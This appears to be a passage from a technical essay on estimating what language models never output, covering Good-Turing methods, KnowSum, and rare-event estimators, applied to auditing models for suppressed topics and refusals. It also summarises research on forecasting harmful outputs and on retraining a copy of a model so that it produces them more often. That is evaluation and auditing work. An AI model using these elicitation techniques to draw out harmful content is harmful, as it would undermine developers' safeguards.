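All these estimates assume that the new text comes from the same distribution as the old. Efron and Thisted say they would not expect their results to hold if the newly discovered works were all business letters. Even a change from plays to poems may violate the assumption. Valenza (1991), in *Are the Thisted-Efron authorship tests valid?*, found that the tests gave consistent results across Shakespeare's plays but not between his plays and his poems, or even among Marlowe's plays. A language model's output distribution depends on the prompts, so an estimate of missing mass, like a count of zero, applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor used.

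The simplest version of the method also assumes that words occur independently, but they tend to cluster. A word that matters to one scene may occur five times there and nowhere else. Because it isn't a singleton, it adds nothing to the estimate of the missing mass, even though a new play would bring new words of the same kind. This clustering makes the estimate too low.

One remedy is to treat each play, or each of a model's answers, as a single draw that contains a set of words. Eriksson does this for butterflies, with each day's catch as one draw, and shows that the simple series still works if the sets are limited in size. But the guaranteed accuracy gets worse as the sets get larger. For 1,000 answers with up to 100 different words each, and a second sample of the same size, the guarantee only limits the typical error to about 4,500 words.

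In Eriksson's extreme example, all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. An expedition that misses the cave has no data for predicting what is inside. An auditor would face the same problem with a model that discusses a whole subject only when a prompt uses a particular phrase.

### Numbers without names

Efron and Thisted say they are "disregarding the labels" of the words, so replacing every word in Shakespeare with a code number would leave all their estimates unchanged. The method estimates the number of unseen words or their total probability, but it doesn't identify any of them. An auditor who wants to know whether a model hasn't yet used "censorship" has to search the model's outputs for that word.

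The estimates also exclude any word that the source would never produce. If Shakespeare knew a word but would never have used it in a play or poem, it has zero probability in this distribution and is not part of the missing mass. The 35,000 words are therefore only those he would eventually have used if he had kept writing the same kinds of work. Similarly, a term that training has completely removed from a model's answers adds nothing to the model's missing mass.

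Suppressing words can even lower the estimates of how much is missing. Suppose a censor had deleted 100 of the words that Shakespeare used only once. The number of singletons would fall from 14,376 to 14,276, the estimated missing mass from 1.625% to 1.614%, and the Chao1 minimum from about 23,790 to 23,460.

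## Theorems and diseases that models can name

Efron and Thisted had no second body of work by Shakespeare to check their predictions against, but a language model can always produce another sample. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called KnowSum to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases nine models could name, including those that had not yet appeared in their outputs.

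Researchers asked each model for 20 theorem names up to 30,000 times, with a prompt that encouraged rare theorems, and for 50 disease names up to 3,000 times. A program looked up each theorem in Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and each disease in the Disease Ontology, which lists 11,872 diseases. It discarded names it couldn't find and merged names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras". It then counted how many theorems had appeared once, twice and so on, and used a smoothed version of Good and Toulmin's series to predict how many new ones would appear in a further sample 100 times as large.

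| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
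| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

The totals measure what a model names in answer to one prompt, although Li and colleagues describe them as estimates of its knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 has surely learned more than 241 theorems, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to have learned more mathematics than GPT-4o. The Llama model's total is higher because its lists are more varied.

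The samples also differed in size. The published shares imply about 570,000 valid theorem names from DeepSeek-V3 but only 17,000 from Mistral. Claude's most common theorems each appeared about 5,000 times, which suggests that it wrote about 5,000 lists instead of 30,000.

### One theorem, four times instead of three

For a further sample *t* = 100 times as large as the first, Good and Toulmin's simple series multiplies the number of items seen eight times by 10^16. KnowSum uses only the first *k* counts and shrinks their weights:

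unseen = *h*₁*n*₁ + *h*₂*n*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*n*ₖ, with *h*ₛ = −(−*t*)^*s* × P(*B* ≥ *s*)

Here *n*ₛ is the number of items that appeared *s* times, and *B* is the number of successes in *k* trials that each succeed with probability 1/(*t* + 1). This is the averaging method that Efron and Thisted used for Shakespeare. For GPT-4o's theorems, tests on held-out data favoured *k* = 8, which gives these weights:

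| Times a theorem appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the estimate | 7.7 | −26.4 | 52.4 | −65.2 | 52.0 | −25.9 | 7.4 | −0.9 |

The estimate of 487 unseen theorems for GPT-4o would fall by about 118, nearly a quarter, if one theorem had appeared four times instead of three. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o but has a lower estimated total, and two such changes would undo this reversal. Li and colleagues present the reversal as a notable finding that fits GPT-4o's larger training corpus, but it could easily be noise.

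Matching errors have a similar effect. Mistral's eight most common "theorems" include "List of Theorems" and "Theorem", apparently titles of web pages. The most common disease for both Qwen and the small Llama model is a rare inherited form of diabetes, possibly because the program counted mentions of more common kinds as this one. Errors in frequent items hardly matter, because items that appear more than eight times have no weight in the estimate of unseen items. But ten false matches that each appeared once would add 77 to that estimate.

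The estimate can also be negative. Suppose 40 diseases appeared once, 30 twice, 25 three times, 25 four times, 20 five times, 18 six times, 15 seven times and 14 eight times. The formula gives −135 unseen diseases, although the 40 that appeared only once are good evidence that some remain unseen. *UCS* (2026), a method for choosing the examples in a prompt, uses a similar estimator and replaces negative results with zero. If KnowSum does the same, that would explain why Qwen's estimated total is 763 diseases, the same as the number seen.

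Li and colleagues estimated that Qwen had no diseases still to name, but when they counted anatomical diseases (those of particular parts of the body) separately, they estimated that it had 95 still to name. These estimates contradict each other, because anatomical diseases are also diseases. Li and colleagues made 18 comparisons between a narrow category and the broad one that contains it, covering each model in both subjects. In four of them, the narrow category has the higher estimate of items still to name.

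### A further sample 100 times as large

To check their estimates, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new items it contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times the size of the visible part. They did not report a test in which it was anywhere near 100 times the size. The existing data would allow such a test, because an auditor could use 300 of a model's 30,000 lists to predict how many new items the other 29,700 contain.

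They chose a factor of 100 because the estimates levelled off at around 80. However, the formula makes estimates level off with any data. For a fixed *k*, the weights approach constants as *t* grows (8, −28, 56, −70 and so on for *k* = 8), so the estimate stops changing even if the model has thousands of rarer theorems to name.

The weights are also too small for very rare items. Of the theorems each expected to appear about once in the further 100-fold sample, about 63% would turn up there for the first time, but the formula counts only about 12% of those. The estimate therefore misses most of the rarest theorems and is also noisy for the others.

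Orlitsky and colleagues proved that, as the number of observations *n* grows, the worst-case error of any method shrinks to zero only if *t* grows more slowly than the logarithm of *n*. Hao and Li (2020), in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*, reached the same limit and showed that it is half as large for predicting items that will appear at least twice. The natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13, so a factor of 100 is far outside the range. The 13 is only a rough guide because the theorems leave a constant unspecified.

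Being inside that range doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. The mathematical guarantees bound the error relative to the largest possible number of new items. For a sample 100 times as large as one of 600,000, that number is 60 million, so a 1% error would be 600,000 theorems. The guarantees hold for every possible distribution, including ones much less favourable than lists of theorems, so the held-out tests are better evidence of accuracy here.

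Eriksson tested a related smoothed estimator on simulated samples of about 1,000 draws. When he predicted five times ahead, which is less than the logarithm of 1,000 (about 7), its nominal 95% prediction intervals contained the true number between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the distribution, and 15% of the time for words drawn from *Hamlet*. His own estimator's intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time for seven of the eight distributions and 78% of the time for the other.

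Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about how quickly items become rarer. If they follow a power law, one estimate of the number of new items is *S*((1 + *t*)^*α* − 1), where *S* is the number of different items seen and *α* is the share that are singletons. With 702 theorems and *t* = 100, the estimate is about 410 new theorems if 70 of the 702 are singletons and about 1,060 if 140 are. The assumption can't hold indefinitely, because the reference databases contain a limited number of theorems.

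### Twenty names in each list

The formula treats the names as independent draws, but a model rarely names the same theorem twice in one list. The Pythagorean theorem appeared 29,848 times in GPT-4o's 30,000 lists, or about once per list. If the roughly 18 valid names in each list had been drawn independently with the same overall frequencies, about 36% of the lists would have omitted it.

This matters little for rare theorems, which would rarely appear twice in the same list anyway. It matters more that rare theorems may appear together. If a model occasionally writes a list about knot theory, several singletons may come from that list, and they carry less information than the same number from separate lists.

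Eriksson's method for butterflies, which treats each day's catch as one draw, also works for lists. With 702 theorems seen and a second sample of the same size, his bound on the typical error of the simple series is about 28 theorems if each draw is a single name, but about 166 if each draw is a list of up to 20 names. Treating each list as one draw reduces the number of independent observations from 600,000 to 30,000, so the guide to how far ahead one can predict falls from 13 to about 10.

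An auditor could avoid the problem by asking for one theorem at a time, but the model would probably name the Pythagorean theorem again and again. Li and colleagues found that asking for more names per list, with clearer instructions, increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total.

### How a censored model can look complete

Like a word that Shakespeare would never have used, a fully suppressed topic produces no singletons, so it adds nothing to an estimate of what is unseen. This matters more for an audit than any of the statistical problems.

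A high percentage does not mean that a model's list of diseases is complete. By KnowSum's estimate, Qwen had already named 100% of the diseases it could name, and Llama 3 70B only 23%. But Llama named 1,777 diseases and Qwen 763, so Llama named at least 1,014 that Qwen did not. Comparing the two lists would identify them. There is no reason to think that Qwen was avoiding these diseases, but the numbers would look the same if it were.

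Sampling settings can change the estimated total without changing what the model has learned. Nucleus sampling restricts each choice to the most likely words, in this case those with a combined probability of 90%. Li and colleagues got their highest estimated totals with nucleus sampling off and the temperature at 1. Turning it on sets the probability of many rare names to zero, so the estimate excludes them.

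Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that pass a check, and retrain on them. In their simplest model, each round multiplies the relative probability of a rewarded item by a fixed factor. If that factor is *e* (about 2.7), an alternative that started out equally likely is about 22,000 times less likely than the rewarded item after ten rounds. The system's outputs become repetitive, and the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass falls even though valid discoveries remain unfound. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore treat Good-Turing as a measure of variety within one batch of outputs, not of how much is left to find.

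The same weakness affects estimates from very small samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have, usually from ten answers. Ten answers often don't include every meaning. For example, if there are five possible meanings, and the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on, ten answers will miss one of the five on average.

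They start with a formula based on Good-Turing. If *n* answers express *k* different meanings, and *f*₁ of those meanings appear only once, the estimated number of possible meanings is *kn*/(*n* − *f*₁). If nine of ten answers about Taiwan state the Chinese government's position and one gives another view, the estimate is 2 × 10 / (10 − 1), or about 2.2. If all ten state the government's position, the estimate is 1, the same as for a question that has only one answer.

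The formula also tends to give too low a number, because it treats the unseen meanings as being as common on average as those in the sample. It fails when all the answers differ, because the denominator is then zero. McCabe and colleagues add a second estimate, based on how far the answers imply each other, and use whichever is larger. When they used the result to correct a measure of how varied the answers are, that measure's mean squared error on biomedical questions fell by more than half for all five models tested. But the second estimate doesn't help with ten identical answers either.

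They use the estimate to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, since many different answers to the same question probably indicate uncertainty. They acknowledge that a model can be wrong even when its answers vary little. A model trained to repeat one official position would show very little uncertainty about it.

### Twelve singletons in 6,000 mentions

The missing mass is more useful to an auditor than the number of unseen items, because estimating it doesn't require extrapolating far beyond the sample. Suppose an auditor collects 6,000 independent mentions of political topics from a model, and 12 of the topics appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of all topics absent from the sample is 12 / 6,000, or 0.2%. If six topics appear twice, Skorski's formula puts the typical error at about 0.08 percentage points.

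For one topic chosen in advance, such as the Great Firewall, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 3 / 6,000, or 0.05%. The missing mass is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. If only one mention in 500 would be new, more answers to the same prompts will add little. The auditor should then change the prompts, consult a reference corpus or search directly for topics the model refuses to discuss.

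Missing mass can be combined with a reference corpus to detect a shortage spread over many rare topics. If people and the model mentioned topics at the same rates, about 0.2% of human mentions would concern topics missing from the model's sample, or 12 in 6,000. Suppose the actual number is 72, and 60 of these mentions concern 50 topics that each make up 0.02% of human mentions. At that rate, each topic has an expected count of 1.2 in the model's sample and would be missing by chance 30% of the time, so no single topic's absence is evidence of an omission. But together, the 72 mentions are six times the 12 predicted from the model's singletons.

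The auditor doesn't need to choose the topics in advance for this comparison, because the missing mass already allows for topics that are absent by chance. People and models must answer the same prompts, the auditor must group their topics in the same way, and the 6,000 mentions must be close to independent. No published audit appears to have used this method. It would detect a shortage but not explain it, and the cause may just be that models repeat their most common answers far more than people do.

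### "Serendipity" and "light"

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured this repetition by giving 105 models 96 prompts that asked for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, a fruit or a tool. Most models answered each prompt eight times. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers. The other answers were much more varied, bringing the total to 122 different words. Much of that variety comes from combining answers from 105 models, so the total doesn't show how many different words any one model would choose.

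Some answers that are common among people were very rare among the models' answers. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of participants in an American study from around 2004, but it was only 3 of the models' 828 answers. At that rate, a set of eight answers from one model would omit it 97% of the time. When asked for a country, 66% of the Americans named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. The procedures differed, since the participants listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first. But developers have no obvious reason to suppress oranges, so a large and consistent shortage is not enough to show that a model is avoiding a sensitive subject.

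Changing the prompt produced different answers. In an earlier version of the census, 44 models named only four different fruits. When asked for an unusual fruit, the same models named 12, and 44% of the answers were "durian". An estimate based on the first prompt could not have predicted these results. Switching off reasoning also made the answers of 22 out of 25 models less conventional.

Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. Before instruction training, 23% of the answers from OLMo 3.1 32B matched the most common answer among the 105 models. The share rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, and changed little in later stages. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. Before fine-tuning, the model already ranked the most common answer first among the likely candidates in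 68% of categories, so fine-tuning mostly strengthened an existing preference.

Poems give a model more room for variety than one-word answers do. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1,130,888 poems from 16 open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Someone who read a few dozen of these poems might conclude that the models have a tiny vocabulary.

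In the full collection, however, each model used between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs of rhyming words within two lines of each other. A pair that occurs in one poem in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000 poems, but only about a 0.1% chance of being missing from the roughly 70,000 poems from each model. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models have large vocabularies but rely on a small part of them.

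The most common 1% of words accounted for between 46% and 62% of word use in the models' poems, counting each word once per poem, and 25% in 1,442 published human poems. The real gap is probably smaller, because the model collections are larger. A larger collection contains more different words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers a larger share of the text. Comparing the human poems with 1,442 poems from each model would be fairer.

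Some words are missing even from a sample this large. Only the three Gemma models used "initially", "remarkably" or "relatively", so these words are absent from roughly 900,000 poems by the other 13 models. By the rule of three, those models use "initially" in fewer than about 3 poems per million. The word is certainly in their vocabulary, and it is probably absent because it is seldom useful in poems.

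Large samples also collect more errors. Matthews and Hamilton found strings such as "unwavsystem", apparently produced when an OLMo model wrote "system" in place of the apostrophe in "unwav'ring". An error that occurs only once counts as a singleton, so an auditor should read the singletons before using them to estimate the missing mass.

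## Estimating the probability of outputs that never appear in a sample

Thirteen of the models in Matthews and Hamilton's study never used "initially" in roughly 900,000 poems. They may use it once in a million poems or once in a trillion. Even at one in a million, a collection of that size would lack the word 41% of the time, so its absence does little to distinguish the two rates. Wu and Hilton (2024) make the same point in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where they note that the sample average is almost always zero whether the probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

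A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, including tokens that never appear in a sample. Anyone who can run the model's weights, or use an interface that returns the probability of any chosen token, can look up these probabilities.

### Scoring a sentence the model did not write

The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from all the text before it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the formula, which for three tokens is

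P(*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | prompt) = P(*x*₁ | prompt) × P(*x*₂ | prompt, *x*₁) × P(*x*₃ | prompt, *x*₁, *x*₂)

The auditor can write a continuation and compute its probability under both the tuned model that users talk to and its base version. For example, the continuation could be "Great Firewall" after the text "China blocks foreign websites with a system called the", assuming "Great" and "Firewall" are single tokens.

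| Token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 40% | 0.01% |
| "Firewall", after "Great" | 95% | 90% |
| Both | 38% | 0.009% |

Comparing the two totals shows that later training made this continuation about 4,200 times less likely. Nearly all of the drop is in the word "Great". After "Great", the tuned model completes the name 90% of the time, so it can still produce the name, which counting answers could not show.

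The ratio applies only to this wording after this text. The tuned model might use "Golden Shield Project" instead, so the auditor should check which tokens gained the probability that "Great" lost. The scores may also differ from how often the deployed model produces a token. Nucleus sampling, for example, usually excludes a token with a probability of 0.01%.

Tuning also changes the probability of almost everything else, so the auditor needs comparable terms as controls. If 50 names of other countries' surveillance and filtering systems typically became three times less likely, the firewall's drop is about 1,400 times larger than the typical drop. If the firewall were no different from the other names, it would have the largest drop of the 51 only 2% of the time. That figure holds only if the auditor chose the firewall in advance. The auditor should also give both models the same text to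 continue, since a base model isn't trained to answer questions and may follow a question with more questions.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure for harmful instructions. They supply the beginning of an answer and look up the probability of one informative keyword. As they note, this gives higher probabilities than scoring the whole sentence, but the result applies only once the beginning has been written. A tuned model that readily completes "the Great" may still almost never write a sentence that leads up to that phrase.

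### Adding up the phrasings

The same idea can be expressed in many ways. Jones and colleagues point out that scoring one exact sentence misses others that give the same instructions in a different order. Adding up the probabilities of every phrasing is infeasible because there are too many possible sequences. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 sequences of just ten tokens.

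An auditor looking for a single token can take a shortcut, which Yang and colleagues use to check their own method. The auditor samples ordinary answers from the model and records, at each position, the probability that the token comes next. The sum of these probabilities over an answer, stopping if the token appears, is an unbiased estimate of the chance that an answer contains it. If the probability is one in a billion at each of 200 positions, the answer contributes an estimate of 2 in 10 million, even though the token never appeared. For the rarest tokens Yang and colleagues tested in 50-token texts from GPT-2, with probabilities near one in a billion, the estimated standard error was 0.74% of the value.

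The same answers provide an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. An auditor could therefore run the base and tuned models on the same prompts and rank all tokens by how much their probabilities fell in the tuned model. The result would resemble a list of negative keywords, but without zero counts to interpret.

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, extend this approach to phrases. At each position in a sampled text, they calculate the probability that the model would generate the whole phrase from there. They tested 7,647 phrases of one to six words on 4,000 texts from GPT-2. The standard error was at most 20% of the estimate for 79.7% of the phrases, compared with 11.4% when they counted occurrences. Phrases of seven or more tokens never appeared in a separate collection of four million texts, but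 the method still gave an estimate for each.

Estimating the probability of a phrase of *L* tokens this way takes about *L* + 1 times as much computation as sampling alone. But half of the 3,700 phrases with reasonably stable results needed at most 1.3% of the computation that counting occurrences would need for the same precision.

These methods can still miss a term that mainly appears after a rare sentence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of naming the firewall after a certain sentence, but writes that sentence in only one answer in 100,000. Elsewhere, the name has a probability of one in a billion at each of 200 positions. The true mention rate is about 9 in a million. But a sample of 4,000 answers has a 96% chance of not containing the sentence. The estimate is then 0.2 in a million, about 46 times too low, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. The estimator is unbiased only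 because it is far too high in the other 4% of cases.

### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

We can't calculate a viewpoint's probability by looking up a fixed list of tokens. Importance sampling can estimate it by sampling from a different distribution, in which the viewpoint is common, and then correcting for the difference between the two distributions. Suppose an altered model expresses a view in half of its answers, and each of those answers is 100,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. The original model then expresses the view in 0.5 / 100,000 of its answers, or 5 in a million.

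Wu and Hilton tested this idea in 2024 on a simpler problem. They fed random tokens to three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a particular token would be the most likely next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs and tested it on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

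Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, was the most accurate method. The second most accurate was a form of activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find such an input. It splits each of the model's internal states into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different states. This turns *n* real states into *n*² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. A simpler extrapolation, which fits a bell curve, was only slightly more accurate than guessing the same number for every token.

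Extrapolation could be valuable if a model has suppressed a term so thoroughly that no search can find it. But it treats the two parts of each state as independent, and avoidance may involve a dependence between them. If a model avoids "censorship" only when the subject is China, mixing parts of states from different subjects could produce the word where the real model would not.

Wu and Hilton's experiment also measures a different quantity from a mention rate, because all its variation comes from the inputs. The inputs are random, and the model always picks its most likely token. An auditor who sends one prompt many times keeps the input fixed, so the variation comes from randomly sampling the model's tokens.

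### Underestimates and overestimates

To rank the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio *r* of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = *r* − ln *r* − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor doesn't have.

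*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss that needs no such adjustment. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, the loss is the integral of (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^−*α* from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*. The small constant *ε* keeps it finite when the estimate is zero. At *α* = 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate that is ten times too high about as much as one that is ten times too low, and a larger *α* penalizes underestimates more heavily. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a method minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual estimate.

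They used it to test a new method that breaks a rare event into stages. Six stages that each have a 10% chance of success, given the previous ones, make an event with a probability of one in a million, and each stage is common enough to measure. At *α* = 1.5, this method was the best on two of Wu and Hilton's three models and tied with activation extrapolation on the other. At *α* = 2, activation extrapolation won because it tends to overestimate. (For the rarest tokens, the "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain by about 48%, since 4.3 billion inputs yield only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.)

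Overestimating the probability of a harmful output is safer than underestimating it. When an auditor is looking for omissions, overestimating hides the problem because a suppressed term seems to have a normal mention rate, while underestimating leads to false accusations. An auditor screening thousands of terms for closer study should therefore prefer an *α* below 1.5, and one about to accuse a developer should prefer a higher value.

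### Rare events in whole answers

Recent methods estimate the probability of whole answers to a fixed prompt. Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They then sample from the copy and correct the results by importance sampling. The table shows how many GPT-2 samples it takes to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts.

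| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from the copy | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was" and "and" appear in that order | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect" appear in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| One rare token appears in 50 | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | about 950 times |

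For the most common event, training the copy makes the method take about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. Most terms that an auditor would expect in 1% or 2% of answers are in this frequency range, so counting is better for them. The largest model in the study had only 2.6 billion parameters and wrote just ten tokens at a time.

The copy may also learn only a few of the ways an event can happen. Its samples can then look consistent even though the estimate is much too low. In an audit, this underestimate would look like an omission.

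*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs without retraining the model. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group similar ones. It copies answers from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. On a small story-writing model, where toxic stories had a probability of about 12 in a million, the best version of the method was as effective as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples.

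They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on three categories of harmful request, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. The spread of their results implies about a fivefold gain over plain sampling for the rarest category and none for the other two, though five runs per category are too few to be sure.

A more useful advantage for detecting omissions is that the auditor can redefine the event after sampling. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story, estimates from the existing samples were off by 1% to 14%, compared with about 60% for two methods that sample from an altered distribution. An auditor could start by searching for "Great Firewall", then broaden the search to any mention of blocked websites without generating new answers.

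### The most responsive prompt in 100,000

These estimates for whole answers are each for a single prompt. Jones and colleagues studied how much the probability varies across prompts and the highest probability they would find in a much larger set. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give harmful information in response.

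One forecasting method gives each prompt the score −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the probability that the prompt produces the output. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *p* for the top prompt by 0.83, so the forecast for the highest probability among 100,000 prompts is about 3.4 in 10,000.

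The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimates are off by a factor of ten on average. The comparison method is a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores instead of only the highest.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts above a set keyword probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
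| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method is clearly better than the log-normal fit, but an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The forecasts covered sets of prompts up to about a thousand times as large as the test set, and the new prompts came from the same source as the old ones.

The mention rate over ordinary prompts is a better measure of an omission than the model's response to the prompt most likely to elicit the term. That prompt mainly shows whether the model can produce the term at all. The worst prompt matters for harmful outputs because one bad answer can be enough to cause harm. But if only one prompt in 100,000 gets the model to name the firewall, nearly everyone who asks about Chinese internet policy will still get an answer that doesn't mention it.

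### A low probability needs an expected one

Developers care about harmful outputs with a probability of one in a billion because people send models billions of messages. But a mention rate of one in a billion can't show that a model is omitting a topic unless it is compared with an expected rate. If each word in a 20-word sentence has a 30% chance of coming next, the sentence has a probability of about one in 29 billion, even though the model isn't avoiding it.

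If the expected rate is 2%, it hardly matters whether the actual rate is one in a million or one in a trillion, since both are far below 2% and a few hundred answers would be enough to detect either with the rule of three. Rare-event methods are more useful when the expected rate is very low. If a base model mentions an obscure protest in one answer in 100,000 and the tuned model does so in one in 10 million, detecting the gap by counting would take hundreds of thousands of answers from each model, while using probabilities might take only a few thousand.

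An auditor who doesn't know which terms to check can compare the models' probabilities more broadly. Re and colleagues estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a tuned model and a reference model, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, averaged over the tuned model's texts. Those texts rarely contain what the tuned model has stopped writing, so omissions are harder to detect. Suppose the reference model mentions a term in 2% of answers and the tuned model mentions it in one in a million. Considering only whether an answer contains the term, the divergence is 0.02 when averaged over the tuned model's answers and 0.18 when averaged over the reference model's.

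It is therefore better to have the base model write the answers, score them with both the base and tuned models, and look for the words whose probability fell most. Unlike a comparison of autoencoder features, this doesn't require anyone to have found a feature for the subject. Many of the largest drops will probably be in web clutter such as "click here to subscribe", which tuning removes for good reason, so someone still has to read the results.

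This search also can't find a term that the developer removed from the base model's training texts, since both models will give it a tiny probability. The expected rate then has to come from human texts or from another developer's model.

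## Models whose omissions are known in advance

When a search for omissions finds nothing, the model may have none, or the search may have missed them. An auditor can find out how much a search tends to miss by first running it on a model whose omissions are known. Such a model serves as a positive control, like a laboratory sample known to contain the substance being tested for.

Tulu-3 is a good control for refusals because its developers published its refusal training data. Rager and colleagues counted 36 topics in that data. Sixteen involve harm or legal risk, such as fraud, hate speech and copyright. The other 20 are mostly kinds of request rather than subjects, such as incomplete questions or questions about the model's feelings.

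Rager and colleagues built a crawler that gets a model to list topics it avoids, then uses each topic as the starting point for another list. Because these lists can be wrong, the crawler tests each topic by having the model write six requests for help with it. The topic counts as refused if at least half of these attempts end in a refusal. For comparison, the researchers asked the model directly what it refuses to discuss.

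| Kind of topic | In the training data | Found by the crawler | Found by direct questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or legal risk | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete or confused requests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 30 | 28 |

The crawler's recall, the share of known topics it found, was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for direct questioning. The paper's abstract gives 31 topics for the crawler, but its detailed results add up to 30. The two methods differ by only two topics, and if they were equally good, both topics would go to the same method half the time. The crawler also needed more prompts.

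Both methods found every topic involving harm or legal risk, but the crawler found only 70% of the other topics and direct questioning 60%. An auditor who cares mainly about dangerous subjects could therefore trust either method more than its overall recall suggests.

Tulu-3 may not actually refuse some of the six topics that both methods missed, which include requests for recommendations and users sharing a challenge they face. The published data shows what the developers trained the model to refuse, but not whether the training worked. If the model recommends a restaurant when asked, the crawler correctly left recommendations off its list. Sending the model some requests from the training data would show whether it refuses them.

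Recall on Tulu-3 also poorly predicts recall on other models. When Rager and colleagues crawled DeepSeek-R1-70B, they found refusals on Taiwan, protests and the Chinese political system that direct questioning missed. Crawling and direct questioning had nearly the same recall on Tulu-3, so a control with the wrong kind of omission can make a weak method look almost as good as a strong one.

### Two lists that miss the same topics

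Most developers don't publish their refusal data, so an auditor would have to estimate how many topics a search has missed. Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed items from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations, where each list is the animals caught on one of two occasions. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, where each list is one inspector's findings.

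Suppose the first list has *n*₁ items, the second has *n*₂, and they share *m*. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears in the first, *m*/*n*₂, estimates the first list's recall. Dividing *n*₁ by this recall gives the estimated total:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

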